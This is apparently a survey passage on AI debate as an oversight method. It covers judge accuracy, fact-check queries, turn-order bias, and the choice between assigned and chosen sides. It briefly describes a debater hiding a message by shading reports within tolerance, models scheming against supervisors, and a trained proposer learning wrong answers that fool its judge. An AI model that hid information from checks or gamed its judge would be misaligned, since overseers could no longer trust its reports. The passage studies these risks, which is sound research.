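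Debate raised the model judge's accuracy from 48% with no information to 76%, about 60% of the way to the 92.5% it scored when it could read the story. Its consultancy score is less informative because, as Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk, this judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, and a judge that always does so scores exactly 50%. The human results don't have this problem, and they show debate ten points ahead of consultancy.

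These numbers are dated, because current models are far better than GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues' finding about quotations is more likely to last. They ran debates in which the debaters could only argue, could only quote, or could do both. Model judges did worst with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could make things up freely, and best with quotations alone. Letting the debaters explain their quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one.

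An exact match shows that a sentence is in the story, but not that the speaker is reliable or that the next sentence doesn't take it back. The opponent had to supply that context and often failed to. When human judges got a debate wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite being told not to.

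Debate stopped helping when Khan and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters. They had GPT-4 debate before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard benchmarks. On nine of them, the judge did worse than GPT-4 did answering alone, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A judge that can work out the answer needs the debaters less, and debaters told to defend a wrong answer often conceded. Earlier one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY, in which judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, also brought no significant gain.

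### A few factual queries

Letting the judge look up a few facts is a compromise between quotations and full access. An experiment in April 2026 suggests that this can make verdicts worse.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, covering their states, political systems and histories. The model also wrote 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering required combining several facts, and the experimenter wanted some uncertainty to remain. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The blockade had forced the state to develop iron smelting, which soon produced more metal than its old bronze industry, while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

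Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Each debater made three statements. Both debaters had the full description of the world. The judge had none of it but could send queries to another copy of the 70B model that did. A query had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the reply was "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

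| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not run |

The 70B judge made about 30 mistakes in 318 debates when it had two queries, compared with six when it could not check anything. The payoff to honesty fell from 0.96 to 0.81, so telling the truth was still by far the better strategy. For the 8B judge, the payoff fell from 0.63 to 0.48.

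The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two causes for the new mistakes. One was misleading fact checks, which explained about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a certain body paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The correct reply was "not addressed", but the model answered "no", which made an essentially true statement by the honest debater look like a lie.

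The other cause, true but irrelevant facts, accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes. The judge picked a claim by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and wrongly took this as support for the debater's conclusion. In the blockade debate, for example, the dishonest side could truthfully say that the state had lost its supply of tin.

A successful check should raise the judge's confidence only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge thinks debater A is as likely to be right as wrong, and checks one of its statements. A debater's statements are true 90% of the time when it defends the truth and 80% of the time when it defends a falsehood, since it can still cite many real facts. If the statement passes, the probability that A is right rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%.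 If the fact checker also rejects one true statement in ten, a failed check leaves the probability at 40%. A judge that relied on this check alone would be right about 55% of the time, and both judges in the experiment did far better by reading the debate and checking nothing. A judge would learn more by checking the claim that decides the dispute, but finding that claim takes some of the skill that the judge lacks.

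The experimenter left open whether these failures reveal a real weakness of debate. The misleading fact checks look like a fault in the experiment that a better fact checker might fix, and the irrelevant facts had much less effect on the larger judge. But people also misread fact checks and trust a speaker for saying something true but irrelevant, so more capable judges may make the same mistakes.

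The perfect score with 20 queries is also uncertain because it rests on only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would get through that many without a mistake about one time in eight. The 70B judge's near-perfect score without queries is strange, since the judge couldn't check any facts. Khan and colleagues had expected that, without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, but the dishonest debaters here often didn't. In the blockade debate, for example, the dishonest side accepted that iron output had overtaken bronze and argued about what it meant. The wording of some answers may also have hinted at whether they were correct, and no run tested this by showing the judge the questions and answers without a debate. Against debaters trained to fabricate, a judge with no queries might do much worse, and even imperfect fact checks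 might help.

Checking statements one at a time can also miss a message spread across many of them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater that wins with the right answer but also wants to influence what the judge learns about something else. In the paper's model, the debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and its opponent can challenge any report. The judge rejects a report only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance, so the debater can encode a hidden message by shading every report slightly up or down. No single check catches this and the verdict stays correct, but the information the debater can pass on grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Looking for a persistent lean across several rounds reduces the problem. The paper measures the information in the transcript, whether or not a judge would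 notice it.

### Questions to the debaters

A judge can also question the debaters. Experiments have found little effect from this, although it should help because the judge knows best what it is unsure about. Khan and colleagues let some human judges comment and ask questions after each round, while others read a finished debate. Both groups were equally accurate. On a larger set of 400 questions with model judges, accuracy was slightly lower when a model questioned the debaters. Elasky and colleagues saw no significant effect in preliminary runs with a more recent model, Qwen3.5-122B, and dropped the questioning.

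Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions in every session, and suspect that this is one reason their debates worked when earlier ones had not. But they ran no debates without questions for comparison, and their debates were also longer than the earlier ones and hid the story completely from the judges.

The most likely explanation is that the opponent already asks the hard questions. It has as much reason to ask them as a suspicious judge does, and it knows which ones to ask because it has read the story. Questioning a debater also gives the judge only another argument from a side that wants to win, whereas querying a neutral source would provide new evidence.

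In consultancy, the judge can question only the consultant. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of their wrong consultancy verdicts. Even a good question may not help much, because if the consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether it is hiding some or whether none exists.

### Better judgment or better searching?

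Elasky and colleagues raise the objection to these results that some of debate's success on hidden stories may come from finding evidence rather than from better judgment. The judge can't see the story, so it relies on two debaters to quote the relevant lines. A good search tool might help the judge just as much. If so, we learn little from the experiments about whether debate would help a judge that has all the evidence but can't follow it.

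In the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Which lines the judges saw mattered more than how many. A dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that exposed the lie, but in a debate the opponent could quote it. Michael and colleagues also think the threat of refutation made unsupported claims more believable, so debaters needed to quote less. If so, debate also helped judges assess claims, but the study did not test this separately.

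The quotation experiment by Khan and colleagues supports the objection more strongly. Accuracy was lower with quotations and arguments together than with quotations alone. If the arguments had helped the judge interpret the evidence, it should have been higher. Competition still mattered, since each debater had a reason to find the lines that hurt the other, but on these questions it helped mostly with finding evidence.

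A more direct test is to give the judge everything. Khan and colleagues did this in their benchmark runs and found almost no benefit, though the models were weak debaters. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tried it with programming problems and logic puzzles, showing the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. It could point out where to look in material the judge already had, for example by naming an input on which a program fails, so that the judge could work through that case. Debate can therefore improve checking as well as searching, but the evidence for this comes from tasks such as programming and logic puzzles, not from QuALITY.

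The objection also matters less when the evidence is too large for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues had such questions in mind, where the evidence might be an enormous image of the sky or the whole internet. A supervisor facing a large body of research or a huge program has much the same problem as a judge who can't see the story, so an opponent that finds the damaging passage would be valuable even if it did nothing else.

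But searching works only if there is evidence to find. Michael and colleagues point out that knowledge drawn from very many examples, like an expert's intuition or a speaker's feel for a language, may have no short passage that proves it. Khan and colleagues raise a similar concern about facts that a model has absorbed in training and can't trace to a source. Unless someone can turn such knowledge into a prediction or a test, the judge can rely only on the arguments.

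## Who speaks first and who speaks last

Even when two debaters have the same evidence, the order in which they speak can decide who wins. It can do so through three separate effects:

- **Place on the page.** A judge may favour whichever argument it reads first, or whichever it reads second, even if the words are the same.
- **An extra reply.** In a sequential debate of three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can answer only two.
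- **The last word.** Nobody can answer the final speech, so a debater can make a bolder claim there than it would risk earlier.

When turns are simultaneous, each debater can answer two of the opponent's three speeches, and both final speeches go unanswered. The debaters' positions then differ only in where their speeches appear on the page.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) separates the effect of speaking last from the effect of the order in which a prompt lists the options. GPT-3.5 judged 1,300 debates from debate.org, chosen so that the last speaker had won the audience vote in half of them. It picked the last speaker about 64% of the time. It also favoured whichever side the final question named second. The labels mattered too, as GPT-3.5 chose "-1" in 76% of debates when the sides were labelled "1" and "-1". Human audiences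 on the site may also have favoured the last speaker, who won the vote in 67.5% of debates in a sample that was not balanced this way. But last speakers may also have argued better, since they had an extra reply.

### Why the last speaker should have an edge

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a game in which two debaters take turns revealing facts. The judge updates its belief correctly on each fact, but considers only a fixed number of them and ignores why the debaters chose them. One debater wants the judge's final belief to be high and the other wants it low.

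Suppose each debater reveals one fact, x for the debater who wants a high belief and y for the other, and let φ(x, y) be the judge's final belief. Then

max over x of min over y of φ(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of φ(x, y)

A debater who wants the final belief to be high does at least as well speaking second as speaking first, because they can choose their argument after seeing their opponent's. The same holds for longer debates.

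How much the last speaker gains depends on the evidence. If each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other, both debaters present their strongest facts, and the order makes no difference. At the other extreme, suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches in a building are on. All of them are on, but the judge thinks that almost every switch is off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge assumes the rest are off and changes its answer from odd to even or back. As long as some switches remain hidden, the last speaker can reverse the judge's answer by revealing another, or preserve it by mentioning something irrelevant.

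Kovařík and Carey are not very worried about the unfairness itself, because a designer can randomise the order or make the turns simultaneous. But they treat a large order effect as a warning, because if the judge would be 30% confident in a claim under one order and 70% confident under the other, at least one of those beliefs must be 20 points or more from the right answer. They also note that real debates might favour the first speaker if the judge anchors on the first account it hears.

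### A model judge that favoured the second speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested turn order on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each of the four debater models kept its answer when the wording changed. The debaters were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater spoke three times, for about 200 words a turn.

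Each pair of models met in 290 sequential debates, two per question, with each model speaking first in one of the two. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates and seldom more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a mismatch in which o3 won 76% of the debates.

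Carro and colleagues point to the extra reply and the last word as the likely causes, but the second speaker may also have won partly because it had the easier side. The first speaker chose its side, and the second speaker took the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often switched sides to suit that judge, although the actual judge never played that character. The first speaker therefore often argued against its own view while its opponent defended that view, and the same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The judge also tended to back the same side of a question whoever defended it, with 86% agreement on average across the sequential debates.

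### Human judges who favoured the first speaker

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite pattern in people. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and decided which side was right. Each side gave one speech in each of three stages (facts, accusations and rebuttals). The same side opened every stage, so the other side always spoke last.

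| Debates | Judge accuracy, true side first | Judge accuracy, true side second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 63% (179 people) | 41% (190 people) |
| Debates without manipulation | 75% (32 people) | 32% (40 people) |

In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique meant to sway the judge, so the second row shows the effect of speaking order more clearly.

The script may explain why speaking last brought no visible advantage. Both debaters were prompted not to answer each other in the accusation stage, and neither could introduce new evidence in its rebuttal. The second speaker therefore could not end with a surprise and gained little from an extra reply. The main remaining difference was position on the page, and people may have anchored on the first account they read.

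A serious weakness of the result is that it can't separate the effect of order from the effect of story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and this never varied within a story, so the comparison is between two pairs of different stories. If order had no effect and readers simply found one suspect in each story more suspicious, that suspect would still be accused first in at least three of the four stories 5 times in 16 by chance. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) doesn't account for this possibility because it treats the 369 verdicts as independent.

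Six language models also judged the four unmanipulated debates and showed the opposite pattern. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This makes it less likely that the first pair of stories was easier, but the models may have their own bias towards the second speaker. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories.

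### The payoff to honesty with position bias

Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the true side speaks first, and a₂ its accuracy when the true side speaks second. A debater who speaks first wins with probability a₁ if it has the true answer. If it has the false answer, the true side speaks second, so the debater wins with probability 1 − a₂. Its payoff to honesty is

a₁ − (1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 1

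The second speaker's payoff is the same, a₂ − (1 − a₁). The advantage of speaking first rather than second is a₁ − a₂, whichever answer the debater has.

The unmanipulated debates of Liu and colleagues give these chances of winning, if one takes the order effect at face value:

| | With the true answer | With the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking first | 75% | 68% |
| Speaking second | 32% | 25% |

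Having the true answer raises a debater's win rate by 7 points in either row, and speaking first raises it by 43 points in either column. A liar who speaks first beats an honest opponent about two times in three. Telling the truth is still the better strategy, because a debater can't choose its place and does slightly better with the truth in either one. Lying becomes the better strategy only if a₁ + a₂ falls below 1, meaning the judge is wrong more than half the time on average over the two orders.

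An incentive this small is hard to detect. A developer would need about 800 debates to distinguish a 7-point difference from chance by two standard errors. About 20 would be enough if the judge were right 70% of the time in both orders. A training algorithm that learns from wins and losses receives the same weak signal.

A simple model shows how much of this is due to position bias. Suppose the judge ignores the arguments and picks the first speaker in a share m of debates, and is otherwise right with probability q. Then the judge's accuracy is a₁ = m + (1 − m)q when the honest debater speaks first and a₂ = (1 − m)q when the honest debater speaks second, so the payoff to honesty is (1 − m)(2q − 1). The bias shrinks the payoff by a factor of 1 − m but can't make it negative while q is above one half. The figures in the table fit m = 0.43 and q = 0.56. Removing the bias entirely would raise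 the payoff only from 0.07 to about 0.12, because these judges were barely better than chance even on the merits. But with a bias this large, the payoff would be only 0.57 even if the judge were always right on the merits.

The two accuracies also help reconcile Carro's result with that of Kenton and colleagues, who found in 2024 that judge accuracy did not differ significantly between sequential and simultaneous turns, and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. When the true side is equally likely to speak first or second, overall accuracy is the average of a₁ and a₂. A judge that is right 60% of the time in one order and 90% in the other has the same overall accuracy as one that is right 75% of the time in both. The second speaker could therefore have a large advantage without changing overall accuracy. Carro and colleagues counted wins by speaking position, which would reveal that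 advantage.

Reports of judge accuracy need to state the order for the same reason. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always listed the correct answer first, so those runs measured only a₁.

### Position bias in model judges

Researchers usually measure position bias by showing a judge the same two texts in both orders and counting how often its verdict changes. A judge that had to choose one text and did so at random would change its verdict on half of the pairs, and some models do no better.

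*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of answer pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the steadiest judge, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

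The direction of the bias differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) covers 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two texts was swapped. The model chose whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. The direction can also depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first summary by 52 to 1 when the article was at the top, and the second by 3.6 to 1 when it was at the bottom.

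These tests used summaries and short answers, but judges also show position bias in debates. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges often showed more of it in debates than in other protocols. Khan and colleagues found similar bias in GPT-4 Turbo and in people, and much more in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But weaker judges are not always more biased. In the debates about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), speaking order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

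Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges choose by position when they can't tell which text is better. If so, position bias will be worst on the questions where a supervisor most needs help.

### Remedies

| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | The extra reply and the one-sided last word | Place on the page still matters, and replies come a round late |
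| Swapping and averaging | The effect of place on the page | Twice as much judging, and it works only if the speeches make sense in either order |
| Random order | Any advantage on average | Luck still affects each verdict |
| Simultaneous closing statements | The extra reply and the one-sided last word | Place on the page still matters, and nobody can answer either closing |

Simultaneous turns give both debaters the same opportunities, but delay every reply until the next round and leave any claim in the last round unanswered. The judge also loses the information in a direct reply, which gave sequential debate its advantage in Glazer and Rubinstein's example. With human debaters, writing time can also hint at who is dishonest. Michael and colleagues showed the judge the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

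**Swapping and averaging** means showing the judge the same debate twice, with the two speeches in each round swapped the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, each debater gets half a win. The average payoff to honesty is still a₁ + a₂ − 1, but the reward no longer depends on which position a debater happens to get. A model can judge both versions without remembering the first, but human judging requires a second person. More verdicts in the same order don't help because, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, no amount of extra data removes a systematic bias.

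A designer can't swap the speeches in a sequential debate, because the judge would then read the reply before the speech it answers. Carro and colleagues instead reran the debate with the other model opening. This can balance all three order effects, but it requires a whole new debate and compares two different texts. Their next study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), switched to simultaneous turns and swapped the speeches for both human and model judges.

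**Random order** takes no extra work. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that using both orders reduced the variance slightly but made no significant difference to mean accuracy, so they considered randomising enough. Randomising is reasonable for measuring a protocol, but it doesn't make an individual verdict more reliable. With the unmanipulated figures above, a judge assigned a random order would still be right only about 53% of the time. In training, random order also doesn't stop a debater from learning a separate trick for each speaking position, such as saving a false claim for a final speech that nobody can answer.

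Order can't be random in a proposer-critic protocol, since a critique has to follow the answer. In the basic version that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, the critic speaks last and may learn to exploit that. In a longer version, the proposer speaks last because it gets a rebuttal.

**Simultaneous closing statements** are a compromise in which the debaters speak in turn, so that each can answer the other directly, and then write closings without seeing each other's. The first speaker can use its closing to answer the second speaker's last ordinary speech, so both have the same number of replies. A ban on new evidence would limit what a debater could gain from a closing that nobody can answer. Unlike the earlier speeches, the two closings can also be presented in either order. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this format.

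A designer can also reduce the judge's order bias or correct for it. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The "equal" option suits training, where two debaters can split a reward, better than a question that needs a verdict. Katoch and colleagues propose estimating a judge's bias and correcting for it statistically. But a change of layout can reverse the bias, so the estimate has to come from the exact prompt that the judge will see. Scoring one answer at a time doesn't eliminate order bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the criteria in a scoring rubric can also bias a model's judgment.

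## Assigned sides and chosen sides

Turn order matters only if the debaters disagree, and whether they disagree depends on who picks the sides. Experimenters have used or proposed four rules for choosing sides. The last column of the table covers the case where a question has two possible answers and both models believe the wrong one.

| Rule | First model | Second model | If both believe the wrong answer |
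|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | Defends the answer it is given | Defends the other answer | One of them still argues for the truth |
| One chooses (open debate) | Picks an answer | Must oppose it | The second may have to argue for the truth |
| Both choose | Picks an answer | Picks an answer | They may both argue for the wrong answer |
| Free critic | Proposes an answer | Agrees or disagrees | The critic may endorse the mistake |

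Consultancy comes in assigned and open versions in the same way.

### One judge, two scores

Suppose a judge sides with a consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of questions. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend and picks the correct one 90% of the time, the same judge is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A debate with 75% judge accuracy would look far better than the first consultancy and worse than the second, although the judge is equally unable to tell when the consultant is wrong in both consultancies.

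More generally, let p be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the truth. Let f_T be how often the judge follows a consultant who is right, and f_F how often it follows one who is wrong. Then

judge accuracy = p × f_T + (1 − p) × (1 − f_F)

When p is one half, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (f_T − f_F)/2. A general tendency to agree cancels out, so accuracy depends only on how well the judge tells right consultants from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo was 54% accurate when it judged consultancies for Khan and colleagues, which means it followed truthful consultants only about 8 percentage points more often than lying ones. Human judges were 78% accurate, a difference of 56 points.

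In open consultancy, the score depends heavily on p, so a high score may reveal only that the consultant is good at the task.

### The case for letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should nevertheless use the open version as their baseline, even if the model might be scheming against its supervisors. During training, the consultant picks a side and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that a less expert judge assigns to that side. After training, the developer no longer needs the judge and takes the consultant's chosen side as the answer.

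Let c_T be how convincing the judge finds the best case for the true answer, and c_F the same for the false answer. If c_T > c_F and the consultant knows this, it gets more reward by arguing for the truth, whatever its other goals. The condition c_T > c_F is the same as a positive agent score difference, the measure Sudhir and colleagues use. *Open consultancy* points out that assigned consultancy also needs c_T > c_F just to do better than chance. To be right every time, its judge must also know how convincing a true argument ought to be, because the judge sees only one side.

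Roger also expects open consultancy to beat debate in some cases, such as when the judge is erratic. Suppose the convincingness of each argument varies randomly with standard deviation σ, around an average of ε for true answers and −ε for false ones, and the more convincing argument wins the debate. Each debate's result depends on a single noisy verdict, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the truth wins only about 56% of debates. In open consultancy, training averages over many noisy verdicts, so a consultant that can't predict the random part does best by always arguing for the truth, and its choice is always right.

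In another of Roger's examples, the judge can read only Spanish, and few of the texts are in Spanish. In a debate about any other text, each side is equally likely to win. A consultant that doesn't know about the judge's limitation argues for the truth every time, in case the judge can follow the evidence. But a consultant that knew which texts the judge could read would lose nothing by lying about the others.

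Choosing its own side also lets a model reason before it commits to an answer. If a question requires a long calculation, a debater with an assigned side may find that the result supports its opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

### Replies to the case

One of the researchers who had used the assigned baseline replied to Roger that none of these advantages is specific to consultancy. A model trained through debate can also do its calculations before choosing an answer. It should also choose the answer it expects to win with, and then debate it against the next most promising one. The fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and open debate.

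The same researcher defended assigned sides as a measuring tool. When a model is usually right, deferring to it already scores well, so a protocol has little room to improve on that score. Assigning sides at random lowers the starting point to 50%, which makes any benefit easier to detect. Nobody intended to answer real questions by asking a consultant to defend a random side. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense for researchers who are trying to get debate to work, but not for those asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

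Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, disputed the assumption that c_T exceeds c_F. An expert can write a plausible proof that √3 is irrational and another that it is rational, and a judge who sees either one alone may accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose between them. An argument's persuasiveness therefore depends on the protocol, and evidence that judges side with the truth in debates doesn't show that they would in consultancies.

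Suppose a judge believes a consultant arguing for the true answer 70% of the time and one arguing for the false answer 90% of the time. In assigned consultancy, where the consultant is equally likely to get either side, judge accuracy is (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 40%. In open consultancy, a consultant trained to be convincing would choose the false answer every time, so accuracy would fall to 10%. Both are worse than a coin toss. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate with very capable models, but considered it an open empirical question when that starts to matter.

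In some of their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used no critic. These runs were in effect open consultancy, since the proposer chose its own answer and only had to convince the judge. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own 67%, peaked at about 73%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. At first, better answers earned more votes, as Roger's argument predicts. Later, the proposer found wrong answers that the judge would accept, as Khan feared. The early gain may have come more from learning mathematics than from choosing honestly, so these runs support Khan's worry more strongly than Roger's hope.

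### Open and assigned sides compared

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared both rules on nine tasks, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges of equal or lesser strength. In three tasks, only the debaters saw the source text. In five, the judge and debaters saw the same text, and in the last they saw the same text and images.

With assigned sides, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on all three types of task, though Kenton and colleagues consider assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

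The open versions reused existing exchanges. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question directly, and only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched that answer were kept. In the debates, the debater with that answer counted as the one that had chosen, and the other as its assigned opponent. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% with a shared text and 71% with images.

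In open consultancy, judges followed a wrong choice about as often as a right one. In open debate, they followed wrong choices much less often, but also right choices somewhat less often.

This advantage does not show up in overall accuracy. On tasks where the text was hidden, judges did better in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did better in consultancy.

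Debate can catch more mistakes than consultancy and still score lower. As an invented example, suppose judges follow right choices 90% of the time in consultancy and 80% in debate, and wrong choices 85% of the time in consultancy and 50% in debate.

| Share of choices that are right | Judge accuracy, open consultancy | Judge accuracy, open debate | Always believing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
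| 84% | 78% | 75% | 84% |
| 71% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

Debate gives more accurate verdicts than consultancy only when the model chooses correctly less than about 78% of the time. But in every row, a right choice is 30 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one in debate, and only 5 points more likely in consultancy. A developer who wants accurate verdicts would use consultancy in the first two rows, or accept the model's choice. A developer who wants to train the model should care more about debate's 30-point gap between right and wrong choices.

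Even that difference doesn't quite measure the model's incentive, because a model tends to choose the wrong answer on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why judges in their study were less accurate when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one. The incentive depends on how well the model would do arguing for each answer to the same question, and measuring both requires assigning sides.

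### What models choose when they know the judge

The researchers in that study treated the model's answer to the question as its choice of side, so the model was not choosing a side in order to win. A model that knows something about its judge may choose differently.

Carro and colleagues tested this with their moral and other contentious questions. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. Then they described a judge who was likely to disagree. For example, one model put duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to switch to the judge's side in both consultancy and debate.

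Switching was probably a bad strategy, because the real judge was told to be objective and, in both protocols, models persuaded it more often when they argued for what they believed.

Yet when Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the quality of two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the one that went against the model's belief over the one that matched it, particularly for clarity and relevance. A developer who rewarded well-made arguments could therefore end up encouraging models to argue against their beliefs, while rewarding wins would, with this judge, have encouraged them to argue for what they believed.

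The link between belief and persuasion may be weaker than it looks. As the earlier results on turn order showed, this judge tended to back the same side of a question whichever debater defended it. If the debaters and the judge had similar opinions, a model would often believe in the side the judge already preferred. Questions on which the two debaters disagreed would give a better test. Since these questions had no agreed answers, the study also can't show whether models would abandon a fact to please a judge.

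It does suggest that a model's plain answers don't reliably predict what it will defend once it has a reason to win. The 84% and 88% above could fall if the model chose its side with a particular judge in mind.

### Why testing and training need different rules

The argument for using both rules has four steps.

1. **A test of whether truth beats falsehood needs someone to defend the falsehood.** Assigned sides provide this on every question. When the model chooses, falsehood gets a defender only where the model errs, which in the 2024 study was 12% to 29% of questions, and probably the harder ones.
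2. **Training can improve only what the model controls.** If the experimenter picks the side, rewards can make the model a better advocate but can't make it more likely to choose the truth. Half its practice goes into defending wrong answers.
3. **If the model picks the side, training makes the winning side more likely.** Let q be the chance that it picks the truth on some kind of question. In a simple model of learning, log(q / (1 − q)) changes at a rate proportional to the average reward for the true answer minus the average reward for the false one.
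4. **Choice therefore rewards the truth only where the payoff to honesty is positive.** Where it is negative, training moves the model towards the false answer. Starting with 90% correct choices only makes this take longer.

A developer should therefore measure the payoff with assigned sides before training a model to choose its own side. Khan's objection limits where this measurement applies, because a positive payoff in debate is no evidence of a positive payoff in consultancy. The payoff may also change as the debaters learn, so the developer would have to keep testing with assigned sides during training.

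Training with assigned sides could still produce skilled debaters who help a judge reach the right verdict, as Arnesen and colleagues intended when they trained debaters this way. But the developer would need to hold a debate for each new question, because the training wouldn't have taught the model to give the right answer by itself.

Assigned sides also help train the judge. Roger notes that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could learn to trust it completely. The consultant would then earn the maximum reward whatever it argued, and training would stop improving it. Roger suggests training the judge on questions with known answers and randomly assigned sides, so that the judge learns to assess the argument without treating the consultant's choice of side as evidence.

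### A critic that is free to agree

When both models choose their sides, they may choose the same one, leaving the judge with no opposing case to hear. This objection applies to the design of Elasky and colleagues, in which the critic decides whether to agree before either model makes a speech. Sceptics see such a critic as part of a more elaborate grader. If they are right, good results with it would not show that adversarial debate works.

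Elasky and colleagues describe the critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. They chose this design to make the comparison with open consultancy fairer, since neither protocol forces a model to defend an answer it rejects.

A free critic's choice to agree or disagree also gives the judge evidence. Suppose the proposer is right 80% of the time, and the critic agrees with 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. When the critic agrees, the probability that the answer is right rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 90%. When it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40%. If the critic must always object, the fact that it objects is not evidence about the answer, so only the content of its criticism can help the judge.

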